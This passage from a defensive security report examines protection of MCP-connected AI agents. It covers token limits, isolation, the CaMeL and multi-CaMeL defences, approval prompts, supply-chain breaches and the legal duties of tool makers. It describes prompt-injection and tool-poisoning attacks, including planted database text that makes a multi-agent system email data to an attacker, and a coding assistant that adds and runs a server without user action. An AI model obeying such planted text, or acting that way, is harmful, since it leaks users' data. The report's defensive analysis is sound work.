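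The rule works only if the authorization server, which issues the tokens, supports it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and tells local servers to take their credentials from the environment, so the rule doesn't protect the five local servers on the firm's machine. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, reported that many implementations still omit both the client's request and the server's check. Even when everyone complies, the rule covers only the token the client sends to the server, and a hostile mail server still holds the mailbox token it needs to work.

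An organisation can also make access decisions centrally instead of leaving them to individual employees. According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP extension lets an organisation assign servers through its identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. The extension would not have covered the "Allow All" grant that gave an outside application access to Google Workspace at Vercel, but a similar restriction in Workspace might have. Context.ai said in a statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions.

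### Secrets, containers and networks

The firm can keep the mailbox token in a separate program, often called a broker or gateway, instead of in the mail server's process. The server sends each email request to the broker, which checks it, adds the token and passes it to the mail provider. A hostile server then cannot copy the token. It can still misuse the broker, but only within the limits the broker enforces and only until the firm stops the server. The broker also becomes an attractive target, as LiteLLM's gateway was.

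Running each server in its own container or under its own operating-system user closes the routes between servers that don't pass through the model. A container gives a program its own view of a machine's files and processes. It protects only what the firm leaves out of it, so if the firm gives every container access to the user's home folder for convenience, a compromised server can again read the settings file with all three tokens.

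A network allow-list specifies the addresses a program may contact and blocks the rest. If the firm lets its local weather server contact only the forecast provider, a hostile version can't send the client list to the attacker's address. It could still hide data in its requests to the provider, but the attacker would need some way to read them there.

Allow-lists are much weaker when a permitted address can carry data to an attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where hostile text can still make the system send a plausible message containing sensitive data. In a real case, the fake Postmark server added its blind copy to emails sent through Postmark's service, so an allow-list containing only Postmark's address would not have stopped it. Gil and colleagues found that in the tj-actions breach, the attacker's workflow at SpotBugs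 uploaded the encrypted secrets to GitHub as a file attached to the run. An allow-list could hardly have blocked that upload, because a GitHub runner needs access to GitHub to work.

An allow-list on the firm's machine also has no effect on a remote server. The firm has to allow a connection to the server to use it, and it can't control what the operator's machines do afterwards.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

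None of these controls stops hostile text from making the model misuse its permitted tools. CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, tries to prevent such misuse by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models with different rights.

Suppose a user at the firm asks the agent to send the March invoice to the address in the client's last email. The description of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, implies the following steps:

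1. A privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address, reads the invoice and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
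3. The interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns only an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The extracted address keeps a label showing that it came from an email.
5. Before the program calls `send_email`, a policy, which is a small function the developer has written, inspects the call and the labels and allows or refuses it.

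If the email also contains an instruction to forward every other invoice, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. Hostile text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the client's. The separation alone doesn't prevent that, so the policy has to, for instance by blocking invoices to any address that isn't in the firm's client records.

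CaMeL by itself protects against hostile tool results but not against tool poisoning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts tool descriptions among the trusted information that may shape the program, so a poisoned description from a hostile MCP server would go straight to the privileged model. The firm would have to write or approve the descriptions and block later changes. Some of this work is necessary anyway, because the privileged model must know the format of each tool's results before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to every description they used.

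### CaMeL's security and its cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, in which the hostile text arrives in tool results. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance. In later tests it also stopped nearly all attacks, but it often reduced task performance much more.

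In the rerun by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), more than twice as many as either of two other defences that work outside the model.

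A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) counted 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL was safe but failed to complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. The test used only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which often failed to produce the kind of program CaMeL needs.

Developers of competing systems ran all four tests and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-ups. The tests show that CaMeL can perform badly with a model that doesn't suit it, but they are poor evidence of how much it lowers performance with the strongest models.

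In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original CaMeL, tested stronger models and asked whether CaMeL still works when an orchestrator delegates to other agents. In their demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database and another sent messages. Each agent ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

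The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

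Their successor, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegated task into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of variables, whose contents that model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, the orchestrator can put a summary in a variable and ask the messaging agent to send "the provided summary" to Julie.

The researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

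| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a second test, with 112 tasks in industrial maintenance, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total drop was about 14 points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to write the whole program in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

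On these figures, CaMeL makes the strongest models considerably less useful for little measured gain in security, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. The reason to use CaMeL is to defend against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general robustness. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Under CaMeL, the model that chooses the actions never reads the attacker's message, so the attacker can't make that model obey by rewriting the message.

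The 14-point figure also understates the loss from the full design, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning policies on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. Without policies, however, the invoice could still go to an address supplied by hostile text.

CaMeL can also label a variable as public when its value reveals a secret. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw. CaMeL can also leak data by retrying after a policy blocks an attempt. Each block reveals a little about the secret data, and enough retries could reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL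 avoids this second leak because it doesn't retry.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL applies a policy only when a tool is called, so a program that breaks a rule in its last step may already have carried out all the earlier ones. With CaMeLoT, the firm could require approval before any payment, whichever path the program takes. If a program fails the check, the system shows the privileged model an example of the violation and asks it to fix the program. Because the check simplifies loops, it can reject some safe programs.

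A less drastic approach keeps the ordinary agent and checks each of its calls against rules outside the model. SecureClaw works this way, and in its developers' test it completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL but let a few attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such rules by inserting the malicious call directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. In a comparison with Progent, another rule-based system, no attack was observed to succeed against either system in the areas where both ran. The interactive version of the *Bounded Agents* system reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points.

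### When the server misuses what it is given

CaMeL and the rule-based systems decide whether a call may go ahead, but they don't control what the server does with the data it receives. At the bookkeeping firm, the program, the labels and the recipient would all be correct, so a policy would rightly let the fake Postmark server receive an invoice for the right client. The server would then add its blind copy.

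No control on the model's side can change this, because the server needs the message to send it. The firm can only reduce what the server receives. It could encrypt the invoice with a password the client already knows, so the server can't read it, or send a link that works only after the client logs in. It could also allow the weather server to receive only a place name, so a hostile operator would learn only that someone is interested in a place such as Leeds.

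### Approval prompts

A person who reads each approval request could refuse a call that the rules allow. But in Invariant Labs' tests, the approval windows hid the important part of the call. A useful window would show the recipient and content in full and highlight anything new, such as an address the firm has never written to.

None of the studies discussed here measured how often people approve such requests in everyday use, or how their attention changes as requests become more frequent, but the workload alone suggests a problem. If the firm's orchestrator makes 100 calls a night and a person needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, the review takes 25 minutes. If only one call in 1,000 is harmful, approving without reading gives the right result for the other 999, and the person gets little practice at spotting harmful calls.

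In the earlier example of 100 independent calls, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten harmful calls cuts the chance of harm from 63% to about 10%. If the reviewer gets tired and catches only half, the chance rises to about 39%.

The firm would do better to request approval only for calls that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions, and calls that involve new recipients or newly installed tools. If five of the 100 calls need approval, reading them takes 75 seconds. Narrow tokens and checks outside the model have to cover the other 95, so approval works best as an addition to them.

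### What existing products cover

The market for these controls is uneven. In April 2026, Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 MCP defences with 49 kinds of attack, sorted by the part of the system that should stop each attack first. They judged whether each defence was positioned to address an attack, but did not test how well it worked.

The network connections between clients and servers had the least protection, with at least 10 of the 13 defences covering none of the attacks there. The best product covered 38% of the attacks in the host, the application that passes the model's calls to the tools. The host has access to the call and its context, so it is the natural place for the approval rules and limits described here.

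Only four of the 13 isolate servers or place a gateway between them and the agent. Most of the others scan tools in advance or monitor them as they run. The paper is inconsistent about registries. It calls them neglected, but its table lists one product, ToolHive, as covering every attack in that group.

### Two attacks, control by control

The tj-actions attacker moved from sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs, reviewdog, changed-files and then agentkit. The Vercel attacker moved from Context.ai to an employee's Workspace account, the employee's Vercel account, a Vercel environment and finally the customers' variables. The table lists the steps each control would probably have blocked.

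| Control | tj-actions | Vercel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens that expire after a day | sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs; probably changed-files to agentkit | Context.ai to Workspace, if the attacker waited longer than that |
| Tokens with narrow rights | sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs; SpotBugs to reviewdog; changed-files to agentkit | Context.ai to Workspace |
| Tokens valid for one server | None, since the attacker used GitHub's tokens at GitHub | None, since the token was meant for Google's services |
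| Secrets kept out of the tool's process | sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs; reviewdog to changed-files; changed-files to agentkit | Environment to variables, where customers had marked them as sensitive |
| Separate container for each tool | reviewdog to changed-files and changed-files to agentkit, if the container held no secrets and couldn't read the runner's memory | None known |
| Network allow-list | Probably none, since secrets could leave through GitHub | None, once the attacker had the token |
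| Approval of risky actions | sonar-findbugs to SpotBugs, if a maintainer had read the changed script before it ran | None, since the employee approved the grant |
| Central control of OAuth grants | Does not apply | Context.ai to Workspace |
| Separation of instructions from data | None, since no model took part | None, since no known step involved a model |

Limits on tokens and secrets would have blocked the most attack steps. The entries are correct only if the attacker had no other way forward, which nobody can know. For example, a token with narrower permissions would have kept the attacker out of the main SpotBugs repository in March 2025, but the attacker could have looked for another project with the same weakness.

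Separating instructions from data would not have limited the damage from the attack in either column, because both attackers used credential paths. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, which used an instruction path, it could have kept the hostile issue from adding steps to the agent's plan. A narrower token would have helped there too, so narrow rights are a sensible first measure for a firm that doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

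### Recovery

After a compromise, the firm first needs a list of every place the tool ran, including the settings files of each AI application, the launchers' caches, container images, automated builds and any other program that depends on the tool. For tj-actions, Gil and colleagues advised users to find every use of the action, review the workflow logs for leaked secrets, replace those secrets and look for malicious activity. Anyone who deletes exposed public logs should save a private copy first, because the logs may be the only record of what leaked.

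Removing a package from a registry stops new downloads from it but doesn't clean up machines that already have a copy. Installed copies of the fake Postmark server kept forwarding emails, and credentials leaked for almost 11 hours after npm removed the malicious versions of Nx. A launcher may also run a cached copy of a deleted package. Even uninstalling the tool may not be enough, since the tampered Claude Code extension left behind a login key and start-up scripts.

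The firm then has to revoke every token the tool could reach, including those of other servers that shared its user account. It should stop the hostile program first, or the program may steal the replacements. Deleting a token from a settings file does not disable a thief's copy, because only the service that issued the token can cancel it. The firm should then try each old token to confirm that it fails. LiteLLM listed its exposed master key for revocation in May 2026, but nobody revoked it. Testing the key would have revealed the mistake months before the October attack.

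Help Net Security reported that Vercel advised affected customers to replace their credentials and environment variables, review their activity logs and look for unexpected deployments. Replacing a variable at Vercel doesn't cancel the old key at the database or payment service that issued it, so customers also had to cancel the key there.

Investigators usually find the latest step of an attack first, and the earliest stolen token may still work when they do. The SpotBugs maintainer learned of the theft only on 21 March 2025, when GitHub's support staff contacted them, and immediately replaced all their tokens. By then, 105 days had passed since the theft and a week since the attack on changed-files had become public. The firm should therefore trace the attack path backwards as well as forwards, and check each account on it for new users, login keys and workflows that the attacker may have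 added to get back in.

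## Who is responsible for securing third-party tools?

The bookkeeping firm can limit what its tokens can access and isolate its servers, but it can't repair a flaw in software that someone else maintains. The protocol's maintainers, developers who build on it, makers of agent software and package owners could all address such a flaw. They disagree about whose job it is, as a dispute between OX Security and Anthropic showed in April 2026.

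### A command that runs even when no server starts

An application has to start a local MCP server before using it. The official development kits contain a function that runs a command, typically the name of a launcher and a package, as a new process. The application and the server then exchange messages through standard input and output, the text channels every process has, so developers call this connection type stdio.

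The function doesn't check what the command does. As OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains, a command that starts an MCP server gives the application a working connection, and any other command produces an error. The error appears only after the machine has run the command.

A developer who writes the command gains nothing from this, because developers can already run what they like on their own machines. The danger arises when an application lets somebody else supply the command. OX's researchers noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that lets users add their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they first suspected a library from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, then traced the behaviour to the official kit.

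OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways an outsider's command could reach the function. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could open its website add a server without an account. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs, but these included launchers that can run other commands. Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote servers on their web pages, but the software behind the pages still accepted requests for local ones.

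Hostile text can make a coding assistant add a server to its own settings file. In OX's tests, the code editor Windsurf made this change and ran the server's command without any action by the user. The other assistants required at least one approval.

### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports 150 million downloads of affected software, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. OX found some of the public servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, which listed 915 copies of LangFlow.

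OX doesn't explain in its announcement, advisory or technical account how it got from 7,000 to 200,000. If the larger number includes the smaller, about 96% of the estimated instances are not open to the internet. An attacker would need another way to reach those, such as hostile text or access to the network they run on. The 200,000 is therefore an upper estimate of how many instances might be vulnerable, and its only source is OX, which sells a product that detects the flaw.

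The direct evidence is much more limited. OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *AI Autopsy* that the researchers had been able to compromise thousands of public servers, but OX claims only the six platforms.

Repairs were also incomplete. OX's April announcement lists ten products with entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. Three, including LiteLLM and Bisheng, had a fix, Upsonic had added a warning, and the other six had only received OX's report. However, the advisory still lists Bisheng as vulnerable in all versions, so its status is unclear. Letta had repaired its own website but, according to OX, not the version that other people install. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and did not get a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. Windsurf had neither replied nor released a fix when Muncaster published in May.

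### What Anthropic and OX each get right

Anthropic told OX that it didn't consider this a valid vulnerability because the user has to permit the "file change" and can refuse it. That reasoning works for a coding assistant that asks before it edits its settings, although OX objects that users may approve the edit without knowing what is in it. But asking for approval doesn't protect a public website where the attacker enters the command, because the attacker would also be the one approving it.

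Anthropic argues more broadly that developers must check any input they pass to the function. It later updated its security policy to urge caution with stdio connections. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour intended. OX names 13 projects, including some from Amazon and NVIDIA, that rejected its reports. Some replied that their products are meant to let users run code, or that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but points out that the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

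The argument has force because the function is meant to start programs. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the flaw "looks more like an application-level input validation failure" than a fault in the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* makes a similar argument about malicious servers, which can already run any code because someone has started them. It warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". But this reasoning applies to a server that the user chose to run, and on LangFlow an outsider could choose the server.

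OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the problem separately. The advisory lists five similar flaws that other researchers had reported one at a time. One was in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's own program for testing servers. If people that close to the protocol overlooked the danger, a developer using the kit for the first time could easily overlook it too.

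OX's proposed remedies would help less than it claims. It suggested that developers should either list the permitted commands in advance or turn on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the kit would run arbitrary ones. The setting would warn developers, but it would block nothing once they turned it on. A list would be stronger, but OX's success against Flowise shows that a list of program names isn't enough. The list would also have to specify the permitted arguments, and users could then add only the servers that the developer had foreseen. Applications pinned to an older kit would also stay unprotected until someone updated them, although OX said a change to the kits would instantly protect everyone downstream.

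Anthropic is right that the missing check belongs in the application, because only the application's developer knows who can supply a command. But the kits' maintainers could still prevent many of these mistakes with little effort, as OX argues, and they could add the warning setting without conceding that the flaw is theirs. Curran expects unsafe configurations to persist for years without such a change, because thousands of separate projects have to correct them.

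### Who can fix an abandoned server?

LangFlow and Windsurf have developers who could release a fix. But coding agents also install outdated reference servers from memory, a pattern Glow Labs named MCPhantom, and those servers have no active maintainers. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow told Help Net Security that four parties could act.

| Party | What it could do | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
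| Makers of agent software | Refuse deprecated servers or warn about them, including those already installed | Other makers' products stay open |
| Model makers | Update what the models know about packages | Changing a model's weights is very expensive |
| Package owners | Fix the flaws, which would protect people who keep the old servers | The maintainers archived the repository in May 2025 and plan no fix |
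| Security companies | Inspect each action before the agent carries it out, using connections that many agents already provide | Only customers who install the check benefit |

Cohen said that the security companies' approach works today and named no obstacle to it, but Glow is itself a security company. The obstacle listed in the table follows from how these companies sell their products. Cohen also said that a fix by the makers of agent software works only if all of them adopt it. That is true for the problem as a whole, but the bookkeeping firm would benefit as soon as the maker of its own agent adopted the fix.

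Developers regularly train new models anyway, which weakens the objection that retraining costs too much. Old tutorials with the old package names will still be in the training data, and that may be the harder problem. A warning at installation would take effect sooner than retraining, if the software shows it to the user instead of relying on the agent to pass it on.

When Glow Labs reported the flaws, the maintainers closed the report as out of scope. They offered to consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which produces a warning but doesn't prevent installation. Removing the package is hardly possible, because npm lets an owner do so only if the package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has a single owner, and has no other public package depending on it. The old GitHub server fails the first two conditions by a wide margin. npm itself removes malware, but Cohen found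 no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable.

Without waiting for any of these parties, the firm can search its agents' settings files for the deprecated packages and switch to the server that the service's own developers maintain, if one exists.

### What maintainers and registries promise

The MCP maintainers have committed to accepting private reports of flaws in the specification and the official kits, including injection bugs, leaked tokens and ways around authorization. Because the kits share much of their design, whoever receives a report must check whether the other kits have the same flaw, so that the maintainers can release the fixes together. Neither this commitment nor the maintainers' authority covers other people's servers, which provide most of the tools an agent uses.

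A listing in the project's registry also doesn't mean that someone has reviewed the server. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that the registry had 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take more than 32,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Kraishan's August count of 21,643 may not be comparable, but reviewing even that many servers would take about six years.

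GitHub runs a separate MCP registry with a confusingly similar name. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX recommends that companies use only this one because it vets servers before accepting them, though this is OX's description and not a guarantee from GitHub. Docker audits the code in its own catalogue, but most of the directories OX tested accepted its trial entry. Companies therefore have to find out what a particular registry checks, since "registry" can mean anything from an open index to an audited collection.

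### Advice from security agencies

Governments have mostly responded with advice. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance on AI agents in general from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Later that month, one of the six, the US National Security Agency (NSA), published guidance on MCP alone.

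The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) tells organisations to choose servers that are still maintained and to review their code as strictly as their procedures allow. It recommends keeping an inventory of every server and its version, isolating each tool, logging each call with its exact parameters, and scanning their networks for unapproved servers. It also favours local servers for private data, which makes sense only if the organisation isolates those servers.

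The NSA's position in the argument between OX and Anthropic is mixed. It says that MCP's security depends mainly on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", which is the division of labour Anthropic defends. But it considers this a weakness and calls for clearer protocol specifications as well as better code. It also criticises the protocol for letting an approved server change its behaviour without new approval. The NSA worked from the November 2025 revision, so some of its criticisms may not apply to the July 2026 revision.

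The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also published advice in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which sorts the threats into categories. One covers failures to check input, the mistake behind OX's findings, and another failures to separate instructions from data, which make prompt injection possible.

None of these documents legally obliges a tool's developer to do anything, and neither does the word MUST in the MCP specification. A customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract, but the bookkeeping firm has no contract with the stranger whose free mail server it downloaded.

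### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does create legal duties, and the first took effect on 11 September 2026. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that until then companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mostly voluntarily. Manufacturers must now report two kinds of event in the software and connected devices they sell in the EU.

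Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers have used in a real attack, and severe incidents, which according to TechTarget include the introduction of malicious code into a product. OX's tests would not by themselves trigger a report, since no attacker was involved. The flaws Glow Labs found would not either, since nobody is known to have exploited them. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace looks much more like a reportable incident, if Cursor counts as the manufacturer of the affected product.

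The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines for manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month.

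Even a prompt warning may come after the attack is over, since the tampered extension and the October version of LiteLLM were each available for less than a day. Reports can still help users find infected machines and cancel stolen tokens, work that took far longer than a day in several of the attacks.

The reporting duty also applies to older products, including those on the market before the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, whereas the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A company that abandons a commercial MCP server would therefore have to report an attack on it but not necessarily fix it. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but a customer's complaint or a news report can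 start the time limit for reporting.

The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, names manufacturers and open-source software stewards as those who must report under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). It limits the stewards' duty to products they help to develop. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* is too broad in stating that "all entities" must now report. The Act defines a steward as an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a widely used software kit could qualify.

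An individual who publishes a mail server and earns nothing from it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, so the Act doesn't require that person to report an attack, release a fix or keep the project going. As a user, the bookkeeping firm has no reporting duty under the Act, but if an attack exposes its clients' personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires it to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

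When the Act's full product rules take effect in December 2027, manufacturers will have to exercise due diligence over the outside components they build into their products, including free ones. A company that sells an agent with the unpaid developer's mail server inside it will be responsible for checking that server. No manufacturer will have that duty if the firm downloads the server itself.
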